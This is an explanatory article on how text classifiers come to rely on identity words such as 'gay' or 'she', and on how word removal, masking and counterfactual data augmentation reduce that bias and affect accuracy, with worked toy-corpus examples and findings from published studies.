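# Counterfactual data augmentation and word removal for debiasing text classifiers, and their effect on accuracy

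## How text classifiers come to depend on identity words

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes. Websites use classifiers to find abusive comments, and a recruiting service can use one to work out a person's occupation from an online biography. Developers build most classifiers by machine learning. People label many example texts, and an algorithm searches the wording for patterns that predict the labels.

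Some of the patterns a text classifier learns involve identity terms, words that name or signal a protected group, such as "gay", "Muslim", "she" or "Mr". A classifier that treats "gay" as evidence of abuse will flag harmless remarks by and about gay people. Two kinds of remedy change the training text. Word removal deletes the identity terms, masks them with one shared placeholder, or drops the sentences that contain them. Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) keeps the original texts and adds copies with the identity terms swapped, so that "gay" becomes "straight" while the label stays the same. A third approach, label balancing, leaves the wording alone and evens out how often each label occurs for each group. All three try to break the link between identity terms and labels. They may also reduce accuracy somewhat, because that link often helps predict the label in the data at hand.

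### From labels to word weights

The simplest classifiers use a "bag of words", which *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) describes as a list with one entry for every word in the vocabulary. An entry is 1 if the text contains that word and 0 if it doesn't. Logistic regression gives each word a weight. To score a text, the program adds up the weights of the words present, plus a constant, and converts the total z into a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training adjusts the weights until the scores match the human labels as closely as possible. The developer picks a threshold, say 0.5, and the program flags every text that scores above it.

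Neural networks are more flexible and can give "gay" one meaning in "I am a gay man" and another in an insult. But training still tends to preserve any pattern that lowers the error on the training labels, and nothing in the procedure stops the model from relying on certain words.

A toy corpus of 1,000 comments, 200 of them toxic, makes the effect easy to compute. No comment in it contains both "gay" and "straight".

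| Comments containing | Total | Toxic | Harmless | Share toxic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "gay" | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| "straight" | 100 | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| neither word | 800 | 130 | 670 | 16% |
| All comments | 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 20% |

A logistic regression that sees only these two words fits best with a constant of −1.64, a weight of +2.05 for "gay" and a weight of −0.56 for "straight". These weights reproduce the last column, with a score of 0.60 for a comment with "gay", 0.10 for one with "straight" and 0.16 for any other. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags all 100 comments that contain "gay" and no others. It gets 820 of the 1,000 comments right, compared with 800 for a program that flags nothing. The crude rule "gay means toxic" therefore raises accuracy by two percentage points, and it should do about as well on any new sample from the same source.

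A real classifier also uses the other words in a comment, which should make it depend less on "gay". If the 60 toxic comments all contained insults, and the training data had enough insults elsewhere, the weight on "gay" could shrink to almost nothing. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, explain why this often doesn't happen. Their network could take context into account, but its training data had few harmless comments containing "gay". Ignoring the context therefore caused few errors, and training only corrects errors. They describe the result as over-generalisation, and blame the size of the dataset and the training method as well as the lopsided labels.

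### How skewed the real data are

Dixon and colleagues worked with comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss the articles. Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon began the collection in *Ex Machina* (2016), for which crowdworkers labeled more than 100,000 comments. Raters marked a comment as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. Early classifiers built on the training set of 127,820 comments gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score.

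To find the cause, Dixon and colleagues listed 51 identity terms and compared how often each occurred in toxic comments and in all comments. "Gay" occurred in 3% of toxic comments and 0.5% of all comments. Multiplying the ratio of these frequencies by the overall share of toxic comments, 9.6% in their held-out sample, gives the share of comments containing the term that are toxic, which is what matters for training. For "gay", this is 3% / 0.5% × 9.6%, or about 58%.

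| Term | Frequency in toxic comments | Frequency in all comments | Implied share toxic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 24% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 12% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 3% |

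The last column is approximate because the published frequencies are rounded, but the 60% in the toy corpus is realistic. The training set had roughly 640 comments with "gay", about 370 of them toxic, which left fewer than 300 harmless examples from which the network could learn that the word doesn't indicate toxicity. The skew also depends more on the particular word than on the group it names. "Homosexual" and "bisexual" both name sexual minorities but are at opposite ends of the table, though "bisexual" occurs in only about 40 comments. Toxic comments also tend to be short, and a short comment has few other words that could account for its label. Dixon and colleagues' remedy was to add harmless text containing the affected terms.

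Comments that refer to certain identities are toxic more often than comments overall, even when human raters rather than a word list identify them. A word list could exaggerate this skew because it misses harmless discussion that uses other phrases. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) at Jigsaw, a technology unit of Google, released Civil Comments, a collection of 1.8 million comments from online news sites. They had raters mark which identities 450,000 of the comments refer to, so a comment about "same-sex marriage" counts even if it contains no listed term. Raters found 8% of all comments toxic, but 28% of those that refer to homosexual people, 23% of those that refer to heterosexual people and 14% of those that refer to women. Discussion of any sexual orientation seems to attract hostile comments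 on these sites.

Borkan and colleagues list several possible sources of the skew: the forum's users, the labellers' biases, and the way researchers choose what to label. The last is clearest in the tweets Waseem and Hovy collected for *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?* (2016). They searched Twitter for terms such as "feminazi" and "islam terrorism", and for the hashtag of an Australian cooking show whose female contestants drew sexist abuse. Of the 16,914 tweets they labelled, 3,383 were sexist and 1,972 racist, and all the racist ones came from nine users. They intended the search to find harmless uses of the same words too, and it found some. But when they trained a logistic regression on short strings of letters, the strongest predictors of racism included "isla", "slam" and "musl", and those of sexism included "wom", "girl" and "fem", along with pieces of the word "sexist" and of a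 slur.

Park, Shin and Fung (2018), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, trained neural networks on about 18,000 tweets from this line of work, leaving out the racist ones. The classifiers treated "You are a good woman" as sexist.

Classifiers can also come to depend on identity words when the labels have nothing to do with abuse. Bias in Bios, a dataset built by De-Arteaga and colleagues, contains 397,340 English biographies from the web, covering 28 occupations from professor (118,400 biographies) to rapper (1,406). The task is to predict a person's occupation from their biography, with the first sentence removed because it states the occupation. Pronouns reveal the person's gender, and some occupations are mostly female and others mostly male, so a classifier can rely on "she" and "he" instead of evidence about the person's work.

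Recent commercial systems have the same problem. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial moderation services during 2024 and estimated how much each word contributed to their mistakes on two hate-speech datasets. For four of the five services, "gay" was among the five words that contributed most to harmless text being flagged in at least one of the datasets. One of the datasets, HateXplain, has the familiar skew, with 85% of the sentences that contain a neutral word for a marginalised group labelled "hate speech".

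General-purpose language models prompted to moderate comments also flag harmless text. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of GPT-4o's false alarms contained no slur, insult or other offensive term. Putting a topic cue before the comment also changed the false alarm rates of the models tested. The study's offensive terms are not the same as identity terms, so the result doesn't directly measure dependence on identity words. It does suggest that large models form associations with whole topics as well as single words, which would be a problem for any remedy based on a word list.

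### Measures of performance

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier from the toy corpus produces 60 true positives (toxic comments it flags), 40 false positives (harmless comments it flags), 140 false negatives (toxic comments it misses) and 760 true negatives (harmless comments it doesn't flag). All but one of the usual measures come from these four counts.

- Accuracy is the share of all comments that the classifier gets right, here 82%.
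- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of toxic comments that it flags: 60 of 200, or 30%. The false negative rate (FNR) is the remaining 70%.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless comments that it flags: 40 of 800, or 5%. The true negative rate is the remaining 95%.
- Average class accuracy takes the share of each class that the classifier gets right and averages over the classes. Here it is (30% + 95%)/2 = 62.5%. A classifier that flags nothing has an accuracy of 80% but an average class accuracy of only 50%, which is why researchers prefer this measure when one class is rare.
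- F1 combines the TPR with precision, the share of flagged comments that really are toxic (60% here). The formula is 2 × precision × TPR / (precision + TPR), which gives 0.40.
- AUC is the chance that a random toxic comment scores above a random harmless one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. The toy classifier reaches 0.64.

AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it can differ sharply from metrics that do, such as accuracy. Hartmann and colleagues tested Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity scorer, on ToxiGen, a dataset of mostly implicit, machine-written hate speech. Perspective had an AUC of 83% but an accuracy of 62%. It flagged 1% of the harmless sentences and missed 75% of the hateful ones. It ranked the sentences fairly well, but the threshold was too high for this dataset.

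All these measures can hide high error rates on small groups. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained DistilBERT, a compact language model, on 160,000 comments from Civil Comments. Its overall performance looks good, with an AUC of 0.940 and an error rate of 5.35%. But compared with comments that mention no group, the error rate is 20 percentage points higher on comments that mention white people and about 17 points higher on those that mention Black people or gay people. Comments mentioning these three groups make up less than 3% of the test set (between 129 and 276 comments each), so they barely affect the overall figures. The exact gaps are uncertain with samples this small, and part of each gap may arise because comments about race or sexuality are harder to judge.

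### Measures of fairness

Dixon and colleagues distinguish unintended bias, a property of the classifier, from unfairness, which depends on how people use it. For example, a classifier may score comments containing "gay" too high. If a site deletes every high-scoring comment, it silences people who write about being gay. If moderators instead review the highest-scoring comments first and publish each one as soon as they clear it, harmless comments about gay people appear sooner. The measures below concern only the classifier.

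Most of them are group gaps: they compare error rates on texts about different groups. For a set T of identity terms, let FPR_t and FNR_t be the error rates on texts that contain the term t. Dixon and colleagues define

False positive equality difference = Σ_{t in T} |FPR − FPR_t|

False negative equality difference = Σ_{t in T} |FNR − FNR_t|

where FPR and FNR are the rates on the whole test set. Zero is ideal. In the toy corpus the overall FPR is 0.05, while it is 1 for "gay" and 0 for "straight", so the first measure is 0.95 + 0.05 = 1. The overall FNR is 0.70, against 0 for "gay" and 1 for "straight", and the second measure also comes to 1. Both are sums, so they grow with the number of terms, and values from studies with different word lists are not comparable.

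The choice of test texts matters as much as the formula. Park and colleagues point out that ordinary test data have the same skew as the training data, so a classifier that relies on identity words can still score well on them. Dixon and colleagues therefore generated 77,000 sentences from templates such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything", half of them toxic, with every identity term in the same contexts. Park and colleagues used templates to generate 1,152 sentences for male and female terms. One of their networks had an AUC of 0.906 on held-out sexist tweets but 0.635 on the templates, with equality differences of 0.263 for false positives and 0.305 for false negatives. The same type of network, trained on a different set of 60,000 tweets, 18.5% of them abusive or hateful, had an AUC of 0.999 on the templates, with equality differences of 0.021 and 0.002. This is good evidence that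 the training data were the main cause of the bias, though the two sets differed in size and in their definition of abuse as well as in balance.

For tasks with many classes, De-Arteaga and colleagues use the true positive rate gap. For gender g, the other gender ~g, and occupation y, it is

Gap_{g,y} = TPR_{g,y} − TPR_{~g,y}

where TPR_{g,y} is the share of people of gender g in occupation y whom the classifier assigns to y. Such gaps can make an existing imbalance worse. Take an occupation with 20 women and 80 men, and a classifier that recognises 60% of the women and 80% of the men. It finds 12 women and 64 men, so women fall from 20% of the occupation to 16% of the people a recruiter would see. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the gaps do run in this direction. With names and pronouns available to a bag-of-words classifier, the correlation between an occupation's gap for women and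 its share of women was 0.85.

Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, reduce the gaps to one number by taking their root mean square over the set C of classes:

Gap_g^RMS = √( (1/|C|) Σ_{y in C} Gap_{g,y}² )

Squaring the gaps makes large ones count for more and stops gaps of opposite sign from cancelling. If "toxic" and "harmless" are the two classes of the toy corpus, the gap between "gay" and "straight" is +1 for the first class and −1 for the second. The plain average is therefore 0, while the root mean square is 1.

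Error rates depend on a single threshold. Borkan and colleagues regard this as a serious weakness because sites apply different thresholds to the same scores. One of their alternatives is an AUC across groups, which is the chance that a random toxic comment not about a group scores higher than a random harmless comment about that group. In Surana's classifier, this AUC was 0.76 for comments about Black people, 0.78 for white people and 0.80 for gay people, far below the overall AUC of 0.94.

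The counterfactual gap works differently, in that it compares a text with altered copies of itself. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, write f(x) for the score of a text x and Φ(x) for the set of copies in which another identity term replaces the original one. For a single text,

Counterfactual gap(x) = average over x′ in Φ(x) of |f(x) − f(x′)|

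and the gap for a dataset is the average over all texts that have such copies. In the toy corpus, swapping "gay" and "straight" always moves the score between 0.60 and 0.10, so the gap is 0.50. Garg and colleagues trained a network on a public release of 160,000 Wikipedia comments. It scored "Some people are gay" at 0.98 and "Some people are straight" at 0.02, with "Muslim" at 0.46 and "Christian" at 0.04. Its average gap on short, harmless comments from another forum was 0.14. Hartmann and colleagues keep the sign of the difference, which shows who is worse off: in their audit, sentences with "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than the same sentences with the majority term.

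A classifier's group gap and counterfactual gap can differ because real comments about different groups vary in more than the identity term. A classifier can have equal error rates on real comments about each group and still change its score when the identity term in a comment is swapped. It can also give every swapped pair the same score, for a counterfactual gap of zero, and still make far more mistakes on one group's comments if the wording around the identity term is harder to judge.

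## The case for removing identity words or the sentences that contain them

The main argument for removing identity words is that a classifier can't base a decision on a word it never receives. De-Arteaga and colleagues compare removal to blind auditions, which made orchestras more diverse by hiding candidates behind a curtain.

Removal also takes little computation, since it needs only one pass over the text and adds no training examples. It works with any kind of classifier, and anyone can check it by reading the word list and searching the edited text. It doesn't require a record of which group each person belongs to. This matters in hiring and education because, as Romanov and colleagues point out, anti-discrimination law limits the use of such records there, even for reducing bias.

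Masking, which Garg and colleagues call "blindness", guarantees a counterfactual gap of zero for the listed words. Let m(x) be the text x with every listed word replaced by the same placeholder, and let f be a classifier that receives only masked text. If x′ is a copy of x with "gay" swapped for "straight", and both words are on the list, then m(x) = m(x′), so the gap |f(m(x)) − f(m(x′))| is 0. This holds for any classifier and any training data. Deletion gives the same guarantee because it also makes the two texts identical.

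The guarantee doesn't cover unlisted words or differences in a classifier's performance between groups. Chen, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, trained a logistic regression on the Bias in Bios biographies and then set the weights of all the listed gender words to zero. Swapping those words then had no effect on the true positive rate for any occupation, but for most occupations the rate still differed between men's and women's biographies.

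### How each edit works

Take the text "Mr Lee is gay. He teaches maths", and a list that includes "Mr", "gay" and "he".

Token deletion leaves "Lee is. Teaches maths." These fragments don't matter to a bag-of-words classifier, which ignores grammar, but a neural network that processes words in order may handle them less well. Masking keeps the sentence structure, giving "IDENTITY Lee is IDENTITY. IDENTITY teaches maths." The classifier can still learn that a text mentions some identity, though not which one.

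Neutral rewriting replaces each identity term with an ordinary word that doesn't reveal the group, so "He teaches" becomes "They teach". The simplest version looks up replacements in a dictionary. *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024) does this for gendered words in biographies and changes every first name to "Sam". The first filter in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) replaces names, titles, pronouns and kinship terms with either special tokens or their female counterparts. Using the female counterparts makes every letter look as if it were about a woman. Neutral rewriting suits gender better than other identities, because English has "they" for "he" and "she" but no everyday neutral word for "gay" or "Muslim".

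Sentence deletion removes this entire text because both sentences contain a listed term. If the label applies to the text as a whole, as it does for a toxic comment, the developer drops the example.

All of these methods depend on the list of identity words. Ramponi and Tonelli (2022), in *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, built theirs from hate speech datasets covering Reddit, Twitter, Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront. They ranked word fragments by how strongly each one predicted hate speech across the four, and two annotators separated neutral terms such as "muslim" and "women" from slurs in the top 200. Removing the slurs as well would discard real evidence of hate speech.

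### The toy corpus after each edit

In the toy corpus, masking merges the comments with "gay" and those with "straight" into one set of 200, of which 70 (35%) are toxic. Of the other 800 comments, 16.25% are toxic. A logistic regression trained on the masked text therefore keeps its constant of −1.64 and gives the placeholder a weight of +1.02.

| Edit | Score with "gay" | Score with "straight" | Score for other comments | Accuracy at 0.5 | AUC |
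| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 82% | 0.64 |
| Masking | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 80% | 0.59 |
| Token deletion | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 80% | 0.50 |
| Sentence deletion | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 80% | 0.50 |

Every edit reduces the counterfactual gap from 0.50 to zero. It also lowers accuracy by two percentage points, because the classifier no longer flags anything at a threshold of 0.5. AUC falls more than it would in practice, since these classifiers have no other words to use as features.

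Unlike deletion, masking leaves a placeholder that predicts toxicity, so comments with "straight" score 0.35 instead of 0.10. If a site lowered its threshold to 0.3, the masked classifier would flag all 200 comments that mention either orientation, including 130 harmless ones. It would treat gay and straight people equally but put anyone who mentioned sexual orientation at a disadvantage. The false positive equality difference would be 1.675, compared with 1 for the unedited classifier at the same threshold.

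Deleting sentences wastes more training data than the other edits. It discards 20% of the comments and 35% of the toxic ones, including any insults that could have helped the classifier recognise abuse of other groups. It also leaves the classifier untrained on both words. A logistic regression ignores words it has no weights for, but words missing from the training data still affect the predictions of many neural networks.

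### Editing the training text, the incoming text or both

Removal guarantees a zero gap only if the same edit is applied to the training text and to each new text before the classifier scores it. Editing only the new text removes words that the classifier has learned to use. For example, if a site deletes "gay" and "straight" from new comments but keeps the original toy classifier, every comment scores 0.16, even though 20% of comments are toxic.

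Editing only the training text is riskier with modern models, because most of them have already learned the identity words from other text. Developers usually start with a model pretrained on a huge body of general text, then train it further on their own labelled examples. De-Arteaga and colleagues found a similar problem in a network built on pretrained word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent word meanings. They trained it on biographies without "she" and then tested it on biographies that contained the word. The network put much more weight on "she" than a network trained with the word included. They suggest that the embeddings let the network interpret "she", which then acted as a stronger gender signal than any in its training biographies.

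Jentzsch and Turan (2023), in *Gender Bias in BERT*, tested this on a larger scale. They trained 63 classifiers to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, starting from seven pretrained models of the BERT family. Some were trained on the original reviews, some on reviews without gender terms and some on reviews with swapped copies added. The researchers then made an all-male and an all-female version of each test review and compared the scores. The difference was statistically significant for 57 of the 63 classifiers, and 41 of those rated the male versions more positively. The exceptions they name had all been trained with swapped copies. With a test set of 25,000 reviews, even a tiny difference can be significant, so the count doesn't show that the biases were large. But removing gender terms from the training reviews didn't stop those terms from affecting the classifiers' scores,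 and Jentzsch and Turan conclude that most of the bias came from pretraining.

Deleting sentences always creates this mismatch, because a developer can drop comments that mention gay people from the training data, but a moderation system still has to classify such comments when users post them.

### Scrubbing the biographies

The best-known test of token deletion is the scrubbing experiment in Bias in Bios. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted each subject's first name and eleven other words: "he", "she", "her", "his", "him", "hers", "himself", "herself", "mr", "mrs" and "ms". They trained on 258,370 biographies and tested on 99,335, once with these words in both sets and once with them deleted from both.

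They compared three ways of representing a biography. The first was a bag of words, and the second was the average of the pretrained embeddings of its words. For both, the classifier was a set of logistic regressions, each separating one occupation from all the rest. The third was a recurrent neural network that reads the text word by word in both directions and then gives each word an attention weight. Words with larger weights contribute more to the prediction.

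Before scrubbing, the bag-of-words classifier recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set and 11.6% of those it identified correctly. Removing first names and swapping the other gender words changed the predicted occupation for 5.5% of biographies with the bag of words, 12.2% with the averaged embeddings and 4.6% with the recurrent network. Scrubbing removes all these words, so swapping them beforehand can't change any prediction.

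Scrubbing left the accuracy of all three classifiers roughly the same and reduced the gender gaps. Romanov and colleagues, an overlapping team, measured the gaps on the same dataset with a one-layer network. The correlations in the table are from De-Arteaga and colleagues, and the other figures are from Romanov and colleagues.

| Measure | With names and gender words | Scrubbed |
| --- | --- | --- |
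| Correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women: bag of words | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| The same correlation: averaged embeddings | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| The same correlation: recurrent network | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| True positive rate, averaged over occupations | 0.788 | 0.785 |
| Root mean square gender gap | 0.173 | 0.111 |
| Largest gender gap | 0.511 | 0.385 |
| Root mean square race gap | 0.051 | 0.049 |

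The root mean square gender gap fell by 36%, while the average true positive rate fell by only 0.3 percentage points. This is a very good tradeoff, and De-Arteaga and colleagues present it as a case with little conflict between fairness and performance. But the classifiers still tended to do worse on women in mostly male occupations and on men in mostly female ones. The race gap barely changed, which isn't surprising, since first names are the only words on the list that reveal much about race.

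De-Arteaga and colleagues also show that scrubbing would close the gender gap completely if, within each occupation, women and men were equally likely to have any given scrubbed biography. A classifier that sees only scrubbed text would then recognise both at the same rate. To test this condition, they trained new classifiers to guess gender from scrubbed biographies, using 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of 21 occupations. The bag-of-words classifier was right 65.5% of the time and the recurrent network 68.2%, compared with 50% for random guessing, so the condition fails.

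The attention weights suggest which words replaced the deleted ones as signals of gender. In the network trained to predict gender, the words with the most total attention were "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". De-Arteaga and colleagues then measured the occupation network's attention to the same words. After scrubbing, its attention to "women" increased in every occupation, and its attention to "husband" and "wife" increased by less. Large attention weights don't prove that a word causes a gap, and the network also attended to "women" in occupations with hardly any gap. Some of this leakage is due to the short list of deleted words, since "woman" and "female" are identity terms that the researchers could have deleted too. They doubt that a longer list would solve the problem, because too many words in the biographies correlate with gender for it to be feasible to delete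 them all.

### When identity words are evidence

Deleting identity words has little effect on accuracy when they carry little information about the correct label. A biography usually describes the person's work, so a classifier can label it without the word "she". Medical notes seem similar. *Interpretable bias mitigation for textual data* (2021) reports that trimming gendered language from patient notes barely affected the recognition of most conditions. Deletion is likely to reduce accuracy more for hate speech, which targets groups and often has to name them.

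Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, deleted 25 identity words from the training and test text of a dataset from Gab, a social network with a lot of hate speech. They also ran the classifiers on 12,500 New York Times articles containing those words and counted every flagged article as a false alarm. For BERT, averaged over ten training runs, deleting the words raised the share of articles classified correctly from 77.8% to 89.8%, which cut false alarms by more than half. On Gab, the true positive rate fell from 66.8% to 60.1%, so BERT missed about 25 more of the 372 hateful posts, and F1 fell from 0.679 to 0.634. For a bag-of-words classifier, the share of correct articles also rose, from 75.6% to 89.7%, and F1 on Gab fell from 0.596 to 0.534.

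On posts from Stormfront, deleting only ten words lowered F1 from 0.554 to 0.546 and raised accuracy on news articles from 92.3% to 92.5%. BERT trained on Stormfront already classified most of the articles correctly, so deletion had little bias to remove.

Kennedy and colleagues also tried leaving the words in and penalising BERT during training for giving them importance independent of their context. With a strong penalty, the Gab classifier labelled 90.1% of the news articles correctly and had an F1 of 0.667. This matches deletion on false alarms and avoids most of the loss on hate speech, probably because the classifier can still use an identity word together with its context. The penalty is therefore a better option than deletion in this case for a developer who can change the training procedure, though deletion remains useful for someone who controls only the text.

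Ramponi and Tonelli compared removing and masking neutral identity terms on all four of their platforms. They trained BERT on one platform at a time and tested it on that platform and the others. Masking consistently reduced false positives on posts that mention minorities, and it outperformed the other methods they tried on every platform. But it also made BERT worse at detecting hate speech on platforms it wasn't trained on. Both studies suggest that removal makes hate speech classifiers less likely to flag harmless posts but somewhat worse at detecting hate speech, at least when the classifier depends heavily on identity words.

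### Neutral rewriting by a language model

Language models can now rewrite whole passages in neutral terms and fix the grammar, which a dictionary can't do reliably. The mathematical guarantee no longer holds, because a model may word the male and female versions of a text slightly differently.

Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, used GPT-4o to remove gender from medical cases, after excluding cases that mentioned pregnancy, prostate problems and other conditions for which gender matters. They told the model to change "66-year-old male" to "66-year-old patient", "he" to "they" and the Reddit shorthand "28F" to "28", and to leave the medical content alone. Five language models then answered three yes-or-no questions about each case, including whether the patient should see a clinician and whether the patient could manage at home. The correct answer was the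 majority view of three physicians who read the original version.

| Share of correct answers | Clinic visit: original | Clinic visit: gender removed | Care at home: original | Care at home: gender removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physicians | 94.0% | 91.6% | 85.4% | 83.5% |
| GPT-4o | 96.4% | 88.1% | 85.2% | 86.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.5% | 88.6% | 90.7% | 88.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 92.7% | 76.8% | 84.4% | 79.6% |
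| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 82.8% | 59.5% | 70.6% | 64.8% |
| MedGemma-27B | 70.1% | 65.9% | 77.8% | 73.1% |

Some of these drops are very large. On clinic visits, DeepSeek's average class accuracy fell from 0.809 to 0.511, about the same as random guessing. Part of the physicians' small decline is expected, because their own votes on the original cases defined the correct answers. The net change in accuracy can also understate how many decisions changed, since answers that become right cancel out answers that become wrong.

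When GPT-4o swapped the patient's gender instead of removing it, accuracy on clinic visits fell by similar amounts, to 79.1% for Qwen and 59.6% for DeepSeek. The drop after removal therefore doesn't show that the models need to know the patient's gender. The rewriting itself may have caused much of the drop, but the researchers didn't test this by having GPT-4o rewrite cases without changing their gender or tone. They also edited only the input text and didn't retrain any of the models, which all date from 2024 or 2025, so the results don't show how a classifier trained on neutral text would perform. The results are still a good reason to test a rewriting step before relying on it.

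### Dropping whole sentences and documents

Sentence deletion is most common when developers prepare pretraining data and filter web text with blocklists of unwanted words. The lists mostly target sexual and offensive language, though some include identity words. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) lists sentences that contain frequently blocklisted words, including a harmless question about the political power of gays and lesbians.

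The best-studied example is C4, a huge collection of web text for training language models. Its makers dropped every document that contained any word on a blocklist originally written to keep bad words out of a search engine's suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) sorted 100,000 of the excluded documents into clusters by topic. Only 31% were in largely sexual clusters, and other clusters covered medicine, science, law and politics. Words for sexual orientations were more likely to be filtered out than words for racial and ethnic groups. In a sample of excluded documents that the researchers read, 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Most of these documents were therefore offensive or sexual, but the filter also removed harmless text that could teach a model that the words aren't offensive.

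The researchers estimate that the blocklist also removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. They recommend against using blocklists to build datasets from the web.

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, looked for similar effects on sentences that name real people. A word-list filter like the one used to build C4 removed 4.2% of the sentences about Western women and 2.3% of those about Western men. Among people from postcolonial countries and minorities, it removed 3% of the sentences about women and 1.6% of those about men. A second word list, built to catch hate speech, removed less than 1% of the sentences about any of the four groups, so the loss depends heavily on which words are listed. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) extends this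 kind of audit to four pretraining filters and three guardrail models, which screen what a language model receives or produces.

Few studies measure how sentence deletion affects a classifier's accuracy. The C4 researchers expect models trained on the filtered text to perform poorly on text from and about minorities, but they didn't train any, and Stranisci and Hardmeier counted only what the filters removed. The closest evidence is an experiment by Longpre and colleagues (2024), cited by Stranisci and Hardmeier, in which filtering toxic text out of the pretraining data made language models worse at recognising toxicity. That filter removed text for being toxic, not for containing identity words. Sentence deletion could do similar harm, though, because it also removes a disproportionate share of the toxic examples when identity words are common in abuse.

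## The case for adding copies with swapped identity words

CDA weakens the link between a group and a label while keeping the identity words in the text. Once every comment has a swapped copy with the same label, "gay" and "straight" predict toxicity equally well, so treating them differently doesn't improve a classifier's fit to the training data.

CDA also keeps information that removal destroys. All the original texts stay in the training data, including the toxic ones that sentence deletion would discard, and the classifier can still use identity words in context. Masking turns both "gay men mocking gay men" and "gay men mocking straight men" into "IDENTITY men mocking IDENTITY men", while a classifier trained with swapped copies can still distinguish the two. This matters most for hate speech, where Kennedy and colleagues found that deleting identity words made BERT miss more hateful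 posts.

Adding swapped copies changes only the training data, whereas word removal also requires editing every new text. The copies may also counteract associations from pretraining, as they apparently did for some of Jentzsch and Turan's film review classifiers.

### The algorithm

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, gave the method its name. Let D be a set of training texts x with labels y, and let c be a function that swaps the identity terms in a text. The augmented training set is

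D ∪ {(c(x), y) : (x, y) in D}

A developer builds it in four steps.

1. Write a list of word pairs. Lu and colleagues use more than 100, from "he–she" to "wizard–witch".
2. Copy each training text and replace every listed word with its partner, so that "He thanked the actress" becomes "She thanked the actor".
3. Give each copy the same label as its original.
4. Train the classifier on the originals and the copies together.

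The second step is hard because the right replacement can depend on context. "Her", for example, can become either "his" or "him". Lu and colleagues use grammatical tags to choose, so that "her teacher was proud of her" becomes "his teacher was proud of him". Swapping the title in "Queen Elizabeth" would produce "King Elizabeth", so they leave a gendered word alone if it refers to the same person as a proper noun. Swapping words from a dictionary can still produce nonsense, such as the "Spinster of Science" degree in *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023). In some newer systems, including the one in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025), a language model picks each replacement from a list.

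Lu and colleagues first tried the method on coreference resolution (working out which words refer to the same person or thing). They measured bias as the change in the score linking an occupation to a pronoun when "he" was replaced with "she". Augmentation cut this bias by 66% in one neural network and 68% in another. F1 on the original test data barely changed, from 67.2 to 67.4 and from 69.1 to 69.0. Without augmentation, the bias grew during training while the training error fell, as one would expect if gender is a useful shortcut. It grew much less with augmentation.

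### The toy corpus after swapping

After the toy corpus is augmented, "gay" appears in its 100 original comments, 60 of which are toxic, and in copies of the 100 "straight" comments, 10 of which are toxic. In total, 70 of the 200 comments containing "gay" (35%) are toxic, and the same is true of "straight".

The table also covers one-sided augmentation, which uses only the swapped copies, and counterfactual data substitution, which swaps the identity words in each text with a probability of 0.5 and adds no copies. The standard two-sided version of augmentation uses both the originals and the swapped copies.

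| Training set | Total comments | With "gay" | Share toxic | With "straight" | Share toxic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 1,000 | 100 | 60% | 100 | 10% |
| Two-sided augmentation | 2,000 | 200 | 35% | 200 | 35% |
| One-sided augmentation | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 100 | 60% |
| Substitution (on average) | 1,000 | 100 | 35% | 100 | 35% |

A logistic regression trained on the two-sided set gives "gay" and "straight" a weight of +1.02 each, the same as the placeholder gets after masking. Its results therefore match those of masking, with a score of 0.35 for comments containing either word, a counterfactual gap of zero, and an accuracy of 80% and an AUC of 0.59 on the original corpus. CDA does no better than masking here because the classifier's only features are these two words, so it gains nothing from keeping them.

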